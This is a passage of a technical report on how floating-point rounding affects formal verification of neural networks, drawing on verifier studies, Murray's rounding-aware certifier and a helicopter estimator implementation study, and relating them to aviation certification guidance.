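| Fully connected | 51.49 | 51.55 | 46.6 |
| ResNet | 94.03 | 93.05 | 93.8 |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30 | 70.15 | 69.6 |
| Language model, 1.5 billion weights | 45.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 |
| Language model, 3 billion weights | 51.5 | 50.9 | 48.6 |

Switching late to ReLU did better than training with ReLU from scratch in four of the five cases, and Shvetsov and colleagues recommend it. The exception was their ResNet, which matters here because it is the most realistic network in the table that becomes piecewise linear when switched to ReLU. The differences of less than a point could be chance variation between training runs.

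The objection is therefore right that a new project rarely needs a surrogate, even when smooth activations help with training. If developers switch to ReLU late in training, the smooth network is only an intermediate stage, and if nobody has tested or approved it, they have no reason to measure how closely the final network reproduces it. They can pick whichever training schedule gives the best ReLU network, then test and verify that network.

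The objection is weaker when a smooth network already exists and people rely on the tests they have run on it. Retraining with ReLU, from scratch or from the existing weights, may change the network's decisions in ways that accuracy does not measure. Keeping the weights and using many linear segments per activation stays closer to the tested network but makes verification harder. It is also the only option for an engineer who has the weights but not the data to train further.

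## Verified image classifiers run in floating point

Many image classifiers use ReLU throughout, so a complete verifier can analyze them without a surrogate. They have no transfer gap, because the verified network is also the one that runs. They still have an execution gap between the network over the real numbers and the program's rounded arithmetic. An engineer who replaced a smooth network with a verified surrogate would still have to deal with this execution gap.

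The verified property is usually robustness, which means that the classifier predicts the same class for every image within a distance ε of a given one. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class, and it must stay positive for every such image. Rounding matters if it can push a margin below zero.

### False claims from a complete verifier

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) tests classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The verifier, MIPVerify, encodes each ReLU with a 0-1 variable, as the converter proofs do. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, every pixel can change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

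They ran each network with five implementations of convolution available through PyTorch. A claim was false if the verifier had declared the classifier robust around one image, but the program assigned a different class to another image within the permitted distance. They used 32 test images per collection, which gave 320 combinations of image and implementation, and found a false claim in 82.

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
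|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method rearranges a convolution to make it faster, but its rounding errors are larger, and it produced more false claims than any other implementation on both collections. Since the implementations round differently, checking a network on one does not guarantee that the result holds on the others.

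Jia and Rinard deliberately used images for which the verifier's worst-case margin was almost zero, so the 82 cases are not a failure rate for ordinary photographs. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that encloses each ReLU between straight lines. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the images with almost no margin. Its loose bounds happened to leave some room for rounding error. A complete verifier leaves none, so the exactness that makes piecewise-linear networks attractive also makes rounding matter more.

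Some of the false claims may come from rounding in the proof rather than in the classifier, because MIPVerify relies on a solver that works in 64-bit floating point.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying the network for a slightly larger distance than one claims, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. They point out that nothing connects the extra 0.00001 to the size of the rounding error, which could be much larger in some networks. Solving the verification problem in exact fractions would remove rounding error from the verifier but not from the classifier, since no deep learning library they knew of runs networks in exact arithmetic.

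Jia and Rinard consider the correct solution to be bounding the rounding errors of both the verifier and the program, which they call extremely challenging. They also describe a way to make the program's output independent of rounding errors. Suppose every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is any sum of products. If a device's error in the sum is always below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, so every such device agrees with the ideal network. However, the activations now rise in steps instead of along sloping segments, so the engineer has to train and verify a different kind of network. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training for such networks far less.

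*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes checking every possible input on the target implementation for ACAS Xu. This would also avoid the problem, but it is infeasible for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a change of up to 0.1 allows each pixel at least 26 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images to check around a single digit.

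### Bounding the ideal output or the executed output

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so that the range always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound, because it correctly bounds the network's ideal output. They call it practically sound only if it also bounds every output that the device can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound.

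An example from Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, shows why. In 16-bit floating point, adding 0.5, 512 and 512.5 from left to right gives the exact sum, 1,025. Adding the last two first gives 1,024.5, which rounds to 1,024, and adding the remaining 0.5 gives 1,024.5 again, which also rounds to 1,024.

If the verifier adds from left to right, no step needs rounding, so its range for the sum is the single number 1,025. This is correct for the ideal sum, but a device that adds the last two numbers first outputs 1,024. If the verifier uses the device's order instead, the last two numbers add to 1,024.5, which it rounds outward to the range from 1,024 to 1,025. Adding 0.5 widens this to the range from 1,024 to 1,026, which contains both the ideal sum and the device's output.

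To close the gap, Szász and colleagues require the device to always add in the same order, and the verifier to follow that order along with the device's precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary between runs, the verifier has to cover the lowest and highest results of all possible orders. They show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find these extremes, and they suspect that finding them is computationally hard in general. People can exploit this gap to build networks that pass verification but misbehave on a particular device, and all eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed some of these networks.

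An engineer who doesn't know the order of the additions can use an error bound that holds for every order, like the one from Jeannerod and Rump in the motor example. For three numbers in 16-bit arithmetic, the error is at most 2 × 2⁻¹¹ times the sum of their absolute values, which is about 1.001 here. The verifier can then report 1,025 ± 1.001, which covers both outputs. The bound holds even if the order changes from run to run, but it requires a known precision and standard rounding of every addition. It also uses up slack to cover orders that the device may never follow.

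### What engineers can find out about the device

Whether the stricter condition is realistic depends on the software and the chip. Xie and colleagues found that libraries rarely document the order in which they add numbers, and built a tool that infers the order from a library's results on chosen inputs. The summation functions of NumPy, a numerical library, used the same order on all three processors they tested, and PyTorch's summation functions used the same order on all three graphics chips. But matrix products, which make up most of a neural network's computation, used different orders on different hardware.

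Szász and colleagues describe deployment environments as often inherently random. Xie and colleagues found no popular library whose summation order depends on how the chip happens to schedule its work. The two accounts are compatible if the order is fixed for a given setup but changes with the setup. Szász and colleagues list hardware, memory, software libraries and the number of images processed together among the things that can affect the order. An engineer who fixes all of these may well get a repeatable order, which the tool can then identify. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), standard exchange files for networks lack this information, which is one reason some researchers verify C code instead.

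The precision of the arithmetic can also be uncertain. Modern graphics chips contain units for matrix multiplication that add several numbers in one step and cut off some of their digits first. PyTorch's *some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* reports that when these units multiply 8-bit numbers, the 32-bit result may have fewer accurate digits than its format suggests. A rounding bound that assumes ordinary 32-bit additions would be too small for such a chip. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) models three generations of these units in a form that automated provers can use, and shows, for example, that the order of the terms does not affect the result of one such step on NVIDIA's Volta chips.

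Another option is to change the arithmetic so that the order of the terms no longer matters. *CertiSum* (2026) explains that an accumulator with enough digits can add all the terms without rounding and then round once at the end. Every device that does this gets the same bits from the same terms. Fixing an order makes one implementation repeatable, but another may fix a different order and get different bits. Xie and colleagues considered order-independent methods too inefficient for most industrial use.

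### How the verification competition treats borderline cases

The annual competition for neural network verifiers faces this problem whenever a tool reports a counterexample. In earlier years, the organizers accepted a counterexample even if its output fell short of the limit, provided the gap was within a small tolerance. Suppose the limit is 1, the true maximum is 0.99995 and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool could prove the property, another could submit the input that gives 0.99995 as a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

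*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rule. The organizers run each counterexample on an ordinary processor in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running exported networks. The input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and counts against tools that claimed a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against the other tools.

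Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the decisions reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. The rule also helps only with counterexamples, which can each be checked in a single run. A claimed proof covers too many inputs to run them all, so it can be false for the reference program without anyone noticing. PyRAT, which finished third of the 13 tools, is advertised as sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Murray classes its method as a remedy for rounding in the verifier's own calculation, which would not by itself account for rounding in the program that runs the network.

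### Tiny counterexamples to an exact calculation

Murray's work concerns certifiers, a faster kind of verifier that bounds how sensitive a network is to its input. A Lipschitz constant K limits how much a margin can change per unit of distance between two images, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the margin at an image exceeds K × ε, the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of it. For example, if K = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the certifier accepts an image with a margin of 2.

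This check is incomplete because K, the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, usually overestimates the network's real sensitivity. The check might therefore leave enough slack for rounding, as CROWN did in the earlier experiment. Murray tested this on a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

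The search covered classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. It stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each classifier and number format.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Distance between the two images |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A loose certifier can therefore still be wrong, but in the 32-bit format the classifiers normally use, the distances are too small to matter in practice. People usually certify these classifiers for distances at least 70,000 times larger, namely 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Even changing one pixel by one brightness level in an ordinary image file moves the image by about 0.004, so none of the 32-bit pairs could consist of two ordinary image files.

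Murray then searched around each of the roughly 22,500 certified test images, at the usual distances, for another ordinary image that the program put in a different class. The search found none for the naturally trained classifiers, but it could not try every image, so some may still exist. The result suggests that honest developers of small 32-bit classifiers are unlikely to encounter false certificates at these distances. Murray's explanation is that the rounding errors are tiny and most certified images meet the certification condition with some margin. The exact-fraction certifier checks neither the rounding errors nor the margin, so an engineer cannot tell from its answers whether a particular network is an exception.

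### Separating sensitivity from rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding. Two almost identical images can produce outputs that differ by a fixed rounding error, so the ratio of output difference to input distance has no upper limit. Murray therefore keeps the constant K of the ideal network and bounds the rounding error separately.

Let M(x) be the ideal margin at an image x and M̂(x) the margin that the program computes. Let E₀ bound the difference between them at x itself, and let E bound it at every image x′ within ε of x. Then

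M̂(x′) ≥ M(x′) − E ≥ M(x) − Kε − E ≥ M̂(x) − E₀ − Kε − E

The first step goes from the program to the ideal network at x′. The second uses the Lipschitz constant, which is valid only for the ideal network, and the third returns to the program at x. The certifier accepts the image if the last expression is positive for every competing class. In the example above, with E₀ = E = 0.1, the program's margin must exceed 1.7 instead of 1.5, so a margin of 1.6 no longer passes.

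To calculate E, the certifier follows the rounding error through the layers. If Dₖ bounds the error after layer k, then

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ, with D₀ = 0

The factor αₖ is slightly more than the most layer k can stretch its input. The term βₖ is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the number of products in each sum and the size of the numbers. The starting error is zero because the program receives its inputs already in its format. Before using the formula at a layer, the certifier also checks that no result there can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

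Murray assumes that the program rounds each operation to the nearest available number and keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The bound on each sum holds for every order of addition, although the computer-checked version of the proof covers only sums from first to last. The theory also makes four assumptions about the activation function:

1. It acts on each number separately.
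2. It turns 0 into 0.
3. Its slope is limited.
4. The computer evaluates it without rounding.

Tanh satisfies the first three but not the fourth.

### Which activations are exact

ReLU and hard tanh are exact in floating point because the computer only selects a number it already holds. The absolute value is also exact because it only changes a sign.

Floating point cannot compute most other piecewise-linear functions exactly. In the coarse surrogate from the motor example, the segments next to 0 have a slope of about 0.924. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers can produce 48 significant binary digits, but the format keeps only 24, so the computer has to round. Segments farther from 0 also add a constant, which causes another rounding. Multiplying by a power of two is normally exact, because it only shifts the binary point. A LeakyReLU therefore stays exact if its slope for negative inputs is 1/8,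 but not if it is 0.01.

A surrogate with many segments therefore loses this advantage, even though a complete verifier can still handle it. As a result, Murray's theorem no longer applies as it stands. The additional error is small if the program evaluates only the segment it needs. Murray expects an activation that rounds to add only one term to the bound, and notes that published error analyses already show how to calculate that term.

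The same repair would admit tanh if the tanh routine's accuracy is known. The international standard for floating point recommends but does not require that functions like tanh return the nearest available number. Of the 13 libraries that Gladman and colleagues tested, only AMD's and LLVM's do so for every 32-bit input. Some libraries also run different code on different processors. For 64-bit arithmetic, Zimmermann (2026) reported in February in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that no tested library had a tanh that always returned the nearest number. By August, Zimmermann listed more functions that do so in the GNU and LLVM libraries.

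Avoiding tanh thus removes only a small error from the program. The larger benefit is that ReLU and hard tanh give the same results on every device that follows the standard, so nobody has to investigate the library or include its version in the safety argument.

### The cost in certified images

Allowing for rounding makes the check stricter, so it accepts fewer images. The table gives the percentage of each test set that Murray's certifier accepts for a 32-bit program. HIGGS contains particle physics measurements instead of images, and the two EMNIST collections contain handwritten letters and digits.

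| Classifier | ε | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Allowing for rounding error has little effect on most of the classifiers, but on CIFAR-10 it makes the certifier reject 2,722 of the 4,612 images it would otherwise accept. The 62-class EMNIST classifier has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point, so the network's size does not explain the difference. Murray attributes it to the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the sensitivity allowance, K × ε, grows with the permitted distance.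 A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as its permitted distance, measured in the same way, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance is slightly larger than the sensitivity allowance on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it on EMNIST.

The loss also grows with layer width. On HIGGS, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

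Much of the loss comes from worst-case estimates rather than actual errors. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, where the rounding bound is negligible, and measures how much the 32-bit results differ. This measurement replaces most of the estimate for the original image. The certifier can't measure every nearby image, but the 64-bit run also gives a better limit on the size of the numbers inside the network, which tightens the bound for nearby images too. On CIFAR-10, this restores about half of the lost certificates.

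When the classifier itself runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the certifier accepts exactly the same images as when it ignores rounding. At 16 bits, it accepts none. A first-layer unit of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products. Multiplying this number by the relative error of each operation gives 0.0002 in the 32-bit format but 1.5 in the 16-bit format, so the 16-bit error bound can be larger than the sum. The smaller networks also fail at 16 bits because the bound grows from layer to layer. This method cannot certify 16-bit classifiers, but that doesn't mean they are usually wrong.

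Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, a tool that adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis. Even in a configuration that undercounted the 32-bit rounding, ERAN kept 99.6% of its certificates for correctly classified images on MNIST, but only between 1% and 70% on the other four image classifiers. Murray's certifier kept 77% on CIFAR-10 and over 98% on the other four. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics chip.

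Murray describes ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, but two of ERAN's methods were among those that failed the tests of Szász and colleagues. The two assessments differ because Szász and colleagues require a verifier to cover every precision and order of addition that a device might use. Covering one stated kind of arithmetic is easier, but the guarantee then depends on someone checking that the device uses that arithmetic.

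Murray's experiments also used an atypical installation, running the classifiers one operation at a time in NumPy because TensorFlow replaces very small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to cover that behavior with very little loss for 32-bit programs, but the extension has no computer-checked proof. The theory still does not cover operations that compilers merge or the special arithmetic of some chips. The certifier is an ordinary Python program of about 2,000 lines, and only the mathematics behind it has a computer-checked proof.

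### Combining the rounding bound with a complete verifier

Murray applies the rounding bound only to the Lipschitz check, but the first step of the argument, M̂(x′) ≥ M(x′) − E, works with any bound on the ideal margin. As in the motor example, an engineer can use a complete verifier to prove more than the property requires, here a margin above E instead of above zero. This needs neither K nor E₀, because the verifier covers the whole region.

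This also answers Jia and Rinard's objection to extra safety margins. An arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, as they said, but a margin larger than a proven rounding bound gives a guarantee if the verifier controls its own rounding errors. For a surrogate with fully connected layers and ReLU or hard tanh activations, the proof would then cover the running program, as long as the program's arithmetic matches the assumptions behind E.

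## Helicopter estimators: from trained model to embedded processor

Several tools rewrite a network between training and the processor, and each can change the arithmetic that a rounding bound assumes. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA followed two networks through the whole process.

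One network estimates the mechanical loads on the aircraft. It has three fully connected layers and uses ReLU, so a complete verifier could analyze it as it stands. The other estimates the aircraft's weight from 16 successive samples of 20 measurements. It has three layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which carry information from one sample to the next, followed by one fully connected layer. In its standard form, an LSTM unit stores a value c and updates it at each sample:

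new c = F × c + I × tanh(s)

Here s is a weighted sum, and F and I are sigmoids of other weighted sums. Replacing the sigmoids and tanh with line segments would not remove the products, so the weight estimator would still not be piecewise linear.

The study is relevant here because anyone who runs a verified surrogate must also export it, compile it and show that the device reproduces it. Neither network in the study is a surrogate, and the team did not prove any properties of them.

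### Four levels of description

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an engineer can specify a network. Each level adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the specification fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SL0: mathematics | The operations over real numbers and how they connect | The number format and everything below |
| SL1: number format | The format of every value, and what happens when a result is out of range | The order of additions and the formulas for functions such as tanh |
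| SL2: order of operations | Every single addition and multiplication in sequence, and the approximation used for each function | The registers, merged operations and rounding mode |
| SL3: execution | The register or memory location of each value, the hardware unit for each operation and the rounding mode | Nothing that affects the output |

A complete verifier that reasons about real numbers proves a property at SL0, while the device runs at SL3.

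An exporter can make a mistake even at SL0. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image. If the windows do not fit the image exactly, the software pads the edges. In its example, the training library Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads all four. Take a single row containing 1, 5 and 2, with windows two values wide. Padding on the right gives the windows (1, 5) and (2, padding), so the output is 5 and 2. Padding on both sides gives (padding, 1) and (5, 2), so the output is 1 and 5. This difference is too large for any rounding tolerance to cover, so the exporter has to insert a separate padding step to reproduce the original network.

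At SL1, the specification must state what happens when a number does not fit. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. If a program adds 1 to 127, some implementations return 127 and others wrap around to −128.

At SL2, the order of additions matters because each addition can round its result, so an engineer can reduce the error by choosing a better order. Adding 64 numbers from left to right puts an early term through nearly all 63 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, puts each term through only six.

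Processors usually compute functions such as tanh from additions and multiplications, so these functions also need a formula at this level. The short polynomial z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 gives 0.4625 at z = 0.5, where tanh is 0.4621. Math libraries use much more accurate formulas, but two libraries can still return different last digits for the same input.

At SL3, the same source code can give different results depending on how it is compiled. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes x × y + z and rounds once at the end. Separate multiply and add instructions round the product first. In 32-bit arithmetic, let x = y = 1 + 2⁻¹² and z = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, so the separate instructions return 0, while the fused one returns 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A ReLU that receives this result is off with the separate instructions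 and on with the fused one, but its output differs by only 6 × 10⁻⁸ because ReLU is continuous at 0.

Some processors also hold intermediate results in registers with extra digits. When the compiler runs out of registers, it moves a value to memory and the extra digits are lost. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 if 2²⁴ + 1 stays in such a register, but 0 if the program stores it as a 32-bit number before subtracting. In C, a programmer can force the value into memory every time by marking the variable "volatile", which makes the result predictable but slows the program.

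### From Keras to a PowerPC processor

The team trained both networks in Keras with 32-bit floating point and exported them to ONNX, a widely used file format for networks. The programs that turn ONNX files into C code support only some ONNX operations, so the team had to modify the exported files first. Valot and colleagues say such changes are always necessary.

The team generated C code for the load estimator with two open-source programs, onnx2c and ACETONE. Neither program supports the LSTM units in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code with it.

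They compiled the code for the NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems, with optimization switched off. This was cautious, because optimizing compilers are the most likely to merge or rearrange operations. However, the results are therefore weak evidence of how an optimized program would behave.

Valot and colleagues find that ONNX mostly describes a network at SL0, although the definitions of some operations lack critical details. ONNX records the number formats but does not specify what happens when a result is out of range, so it falls short of SL1. The SONNX working group has started to write a safety-related profile that defines the operations more precisely. Gauffriau and colleagues had instead chosen NNEF, a rival format whose specification they considered more formal.

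Valot and colleagues also warn that a converted network may not be equivalent to the original. They would want a qualified conversion tool, one with enough service experience, or a review comparing the two networks. An engineer with a verified surrogate can avoid part of this problem by running the verifier on the final file, after all manual changes. A proof for the first export does not cover later edits or a network rebuilt by hand in another tool.

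### The error budget

Engineers could repeat every training-phase test on the target processor, or they could reproduce every operation of the training library exactly, so that the outputs match bit for bit. Valot and colleagues call the second approach very laborious, and it works only for one version of a library that changes regularly. They report that an earlier attempt to replicate an ACAS Xu network exactly ran into the same difficulty. They propose allowing a small difference in the outputs instead and calculating how large it can be.

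Let y be the true value for some input, T the trained network's output in Keras and D the device's output. Then

|D − y| ≤ |D − T| + |T − y|

Suppose the trained network's largest error on the test set is A, the designer accepts errors up to R, and the device never differs from the trained network by more than ε. The device's largest error is then at most A + ε, so it stays within the limit if

ε ≤ R − A

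The weight estimator's largest error is 0.55 and the limit is 1.0, which leaves an ε of about 0.45 for the device's deviation from the trained network. The study lists 0.44, probably because it used unrounded figures. If the network's largest error had equaled the limit, ε would be 0 and the device would have to match the network exactly.

This is the same reasoning as the slack calculation for a proved limit. In practice, it lets a company separate two jobs. The designers test the trained network against true values and hand over ε. The software engineers then only have to compare the device with the trained network, so they do not need the true values.

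Classifiers have no such simple formula. Valot and colleagues suggest shifting the scores by ±ε in the least favorable way, counting how many answers remain correct, and repeating this for several values of ε until accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

### A flaw in the tightest limits

The designers set limits on several other measures too. The strictest was R², which compares the network's mean squared error with the variance V of the true values:

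R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/V

For the weight estimator, R² was 0.841 and had to stay above 0.83. Valot and colleagues calculated that this allows a difference of ε = 0.008. For the load estimator, R² was 0.821 with a minimum of 0.8, and they calculated ε = 0.015.

These values are too generous. The study assumes that the mean squared error can rise by at most ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where the bias is the average error with positive and negative errors canceling. Take two samples with errors of +1 and −1, so that the bias is 0. If the device adds 0.1 to one output and subtracts 0.1 from the other, the errors become +1.1 and −1.1. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, while the formula allows only 1.01. A correct bound uses the mean absolute error, which is 1 in this example:

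1 + 0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.21

The mean absolute error was 0.053 for the weight estimator and 0.033 for the load estimator, much larger than their biases of 0.017 and 0.0003. The study's rounded figures give corrected limits of about 0.003 for both networks.

### Results by number format

The team compared the device's outputs with those of Keras on 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load estimator. They also ran both networks on an ordinary Intel server, using a modified version of ONNX Runtime that can imitate other number formats. The table gives the largest difference, and "over" marks results the study counts as exceeding its limits of 0.008 and 0.015.

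| Format and computer | Weight estimator (LSTM) | Load estimator (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, server | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Not reported |
| 32-bit floating point, server | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit floating point, PowerPC | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ with both code generators |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16, server | 0.02, over | 0.01, over |
| 16-bit integer, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
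| 14-bit integer, server | 0.002 | 0.01, over |
| 12-bit integer, server | 0.02, over | 0.03, over |
| 10-bit integer, server | 0.03, over | 0.1, over |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the same range as 32-bit floating point but only 8 significant binary digits, compared with 11 in the usual 16-bit format. The study counts a result of 0.01 as exceeding the load estimator's limit of 0.015, which makes sense only if the study truncated the figure instead of rounding it. With the corrected limit of about 0.003, both of these results are clearly too large. The weight estimator in 16-bit floating point, which passed in the study, becomes borderline.

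At 32 bits, the correction makes no difference. The largest difference on the PowerPC is more than 4,000 times smaller than even the corrected limits, and about 75,000 times smaller than the weight estimator's average error against the true weight. For estimators like these, the network's inaccuracy matters far more than the processor's rounding.

An estimator that exceeds a limit may still be accurate, because the limits assume that every difference has the worst possible size and direction. A network in bfloat16 might still have an acceptable R², but the engineers would have to compare its estimates with the true values again to find out.

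### No visible advantage for ReLU

On the PowerPC, the largest difference was 7 × 10⁻⁷ for both networks, even though a computer evaluates ReLU without rounding and has to approximate the tanh and sigmoid in an LSTM unit. The ReLU network had a small advantage on the server at 32 bits but usually did worse in the integer formats. A possible reason, which the study did not test, is that tanh and sigmoid outputs always stay between −1 and 1, so an integer format can spread its values over a small range, while ReLU outputs have no upper limit.

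The two networks have different tasks, layers, inputs and code generators, so comparing them is not a fair test of their activation functions. A better experiment would train the load estimator once with ReLU and once with tanh, then run both through the same tools. Still, the results agree with the motor example, in which the tanh program had slightly less rounding error than its piecewise-linear surrogate.

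The differences were also measured on a finite number of inputs. If 4,288 independent samples contain no difference above the limit, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.07% of similar inputs would exceed it. An estimator that runs once a second could still exceed the limit two or three times an hour. Samples from the same flight are not fully independent either, which weakens the conclusion. Such large differences are unlikely in practice, since the observed ones were thousands of times smaller than the limit. But a proof about every input in a region needs a bound that holds for all of them. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test set for simplicity and leave a sound proof of the limit to future research.

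### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It deals with replication in several objectives, which ask a company applying for approval to:

1. State in advance how far the device's outputs may differ from those of the trained network.
2. Identify every conversion and optimization after training, and check its effect on the network's behavior.
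3. List the properties that the network must keep, and verify that no conversion has harmed them.
4. Assess the differences between the training computer and the target device, including their mathematical libraries.
5. Measure the network's performance again on the test set in the form that will run.

EASA expects the third objective to require special methods such as formal proofs. It waives the fourth if the company verifies all the properties on the target device. An exhaustive check on the aircraft's computer, like the one for HCAS and VCAS, could qualify, but it is impossible for a network that receives continuous measurements.

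The concept paper permits changes such as a different number format or the Winograd method for convolutions, as long as the network's behavior stays within the stated tolerance. The Winograd implementation produced the largest number of false robustness claims in Jia and Rinard's experiments, so the tolerance has to be small compared with the margin by which any proof holds.

ED-324 is a planned industry standard for machine learning in aviation, which the American standards body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. It splits development into two phases. Engineers first train and test the network, then write an unambiguous description of it and build the software or hardware from that description. The implementation must preserve the network's semantics, or meaning. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues took this to mean that the device should exactly reproduce the network's execution in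 the training library. Valot and colleagues propose a looser interpretation, in which the device must still meet every limit the trained network met. EASA's stated tolerances fit the looser one better.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that engineers have to assess an implemented network's fidelity after putting the pieces of software or hardware together, because they cannot check it on the separate pieces. The paper also reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration worries that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluating the finished product.

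EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing ED-324 with SAE International, and the standard is late. An earlier version of EUROCAE's website gave a target date of December 31, 2025. The committee's slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a new target of June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which gives December 7, 2026, as the date of the group's next meeting, still lists ED-324 as a draft. The target is now December 31, 2026, and further supporting documents are scheduled for June 2027.

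Even after publication, the first version will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and it will go no higher than level C, according to the 2025 slides. Aviation rates software and hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA's guidance is also changing. According to EASA (2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The consultation on the third issue closed on August 12.

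### Keeping a proof through export

Under this guidance, a proof that engineers complete before export does not automatically remain valid for the surrogate, and much depends on when they replace the smooth activations. If they do so after approving the trained network, the replacement counts as a later change, and EASA's concept paper requires them to return to the learning phase and repeat verification if such a change affects behavior. If they replace the activations before testing and approving the surrogate, the surrogate is the trained network. The device then has to replicate the surrogate, and that comparison does not include the error relative to the smooth network.

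The concept paper also has a section on surrogate models, where the term means networks that replace a more detailed, usually physics-based, simulation. Companies following it should record the accuracy of the detailed model and deal with the extra uncertainty from the replacement. A piecewise-linear copy of a tanh network does not clearly fall under this section, although someone who relies on old tests of the tanh network has a similar problem.

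The engineers would next list the proved limit among the properties to preserve. Under the error-budget rule, the device's output may then differ from the ideal surrogate's by at most the slack.

Matching the training library is not enough for this, because the library rounds too. When the team ran the weight estimator in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding is negligible by comparison, its outputs differed from those of Keras by up to 6 × 10⁻⁷, probably mostly because of rounding in Keras. A device that copied Keras bit for bit would reproduce the same errors. Test results from Keras would still hold for that device, but a proof about real numbers would apply to it only with a bound on how far its outputs can be from those of the ideal network. On the test samples, the PowerPC's outputs stayed within 7 × 10⁻⁷ of those of Keras, and so within about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ of the 64-bit results.

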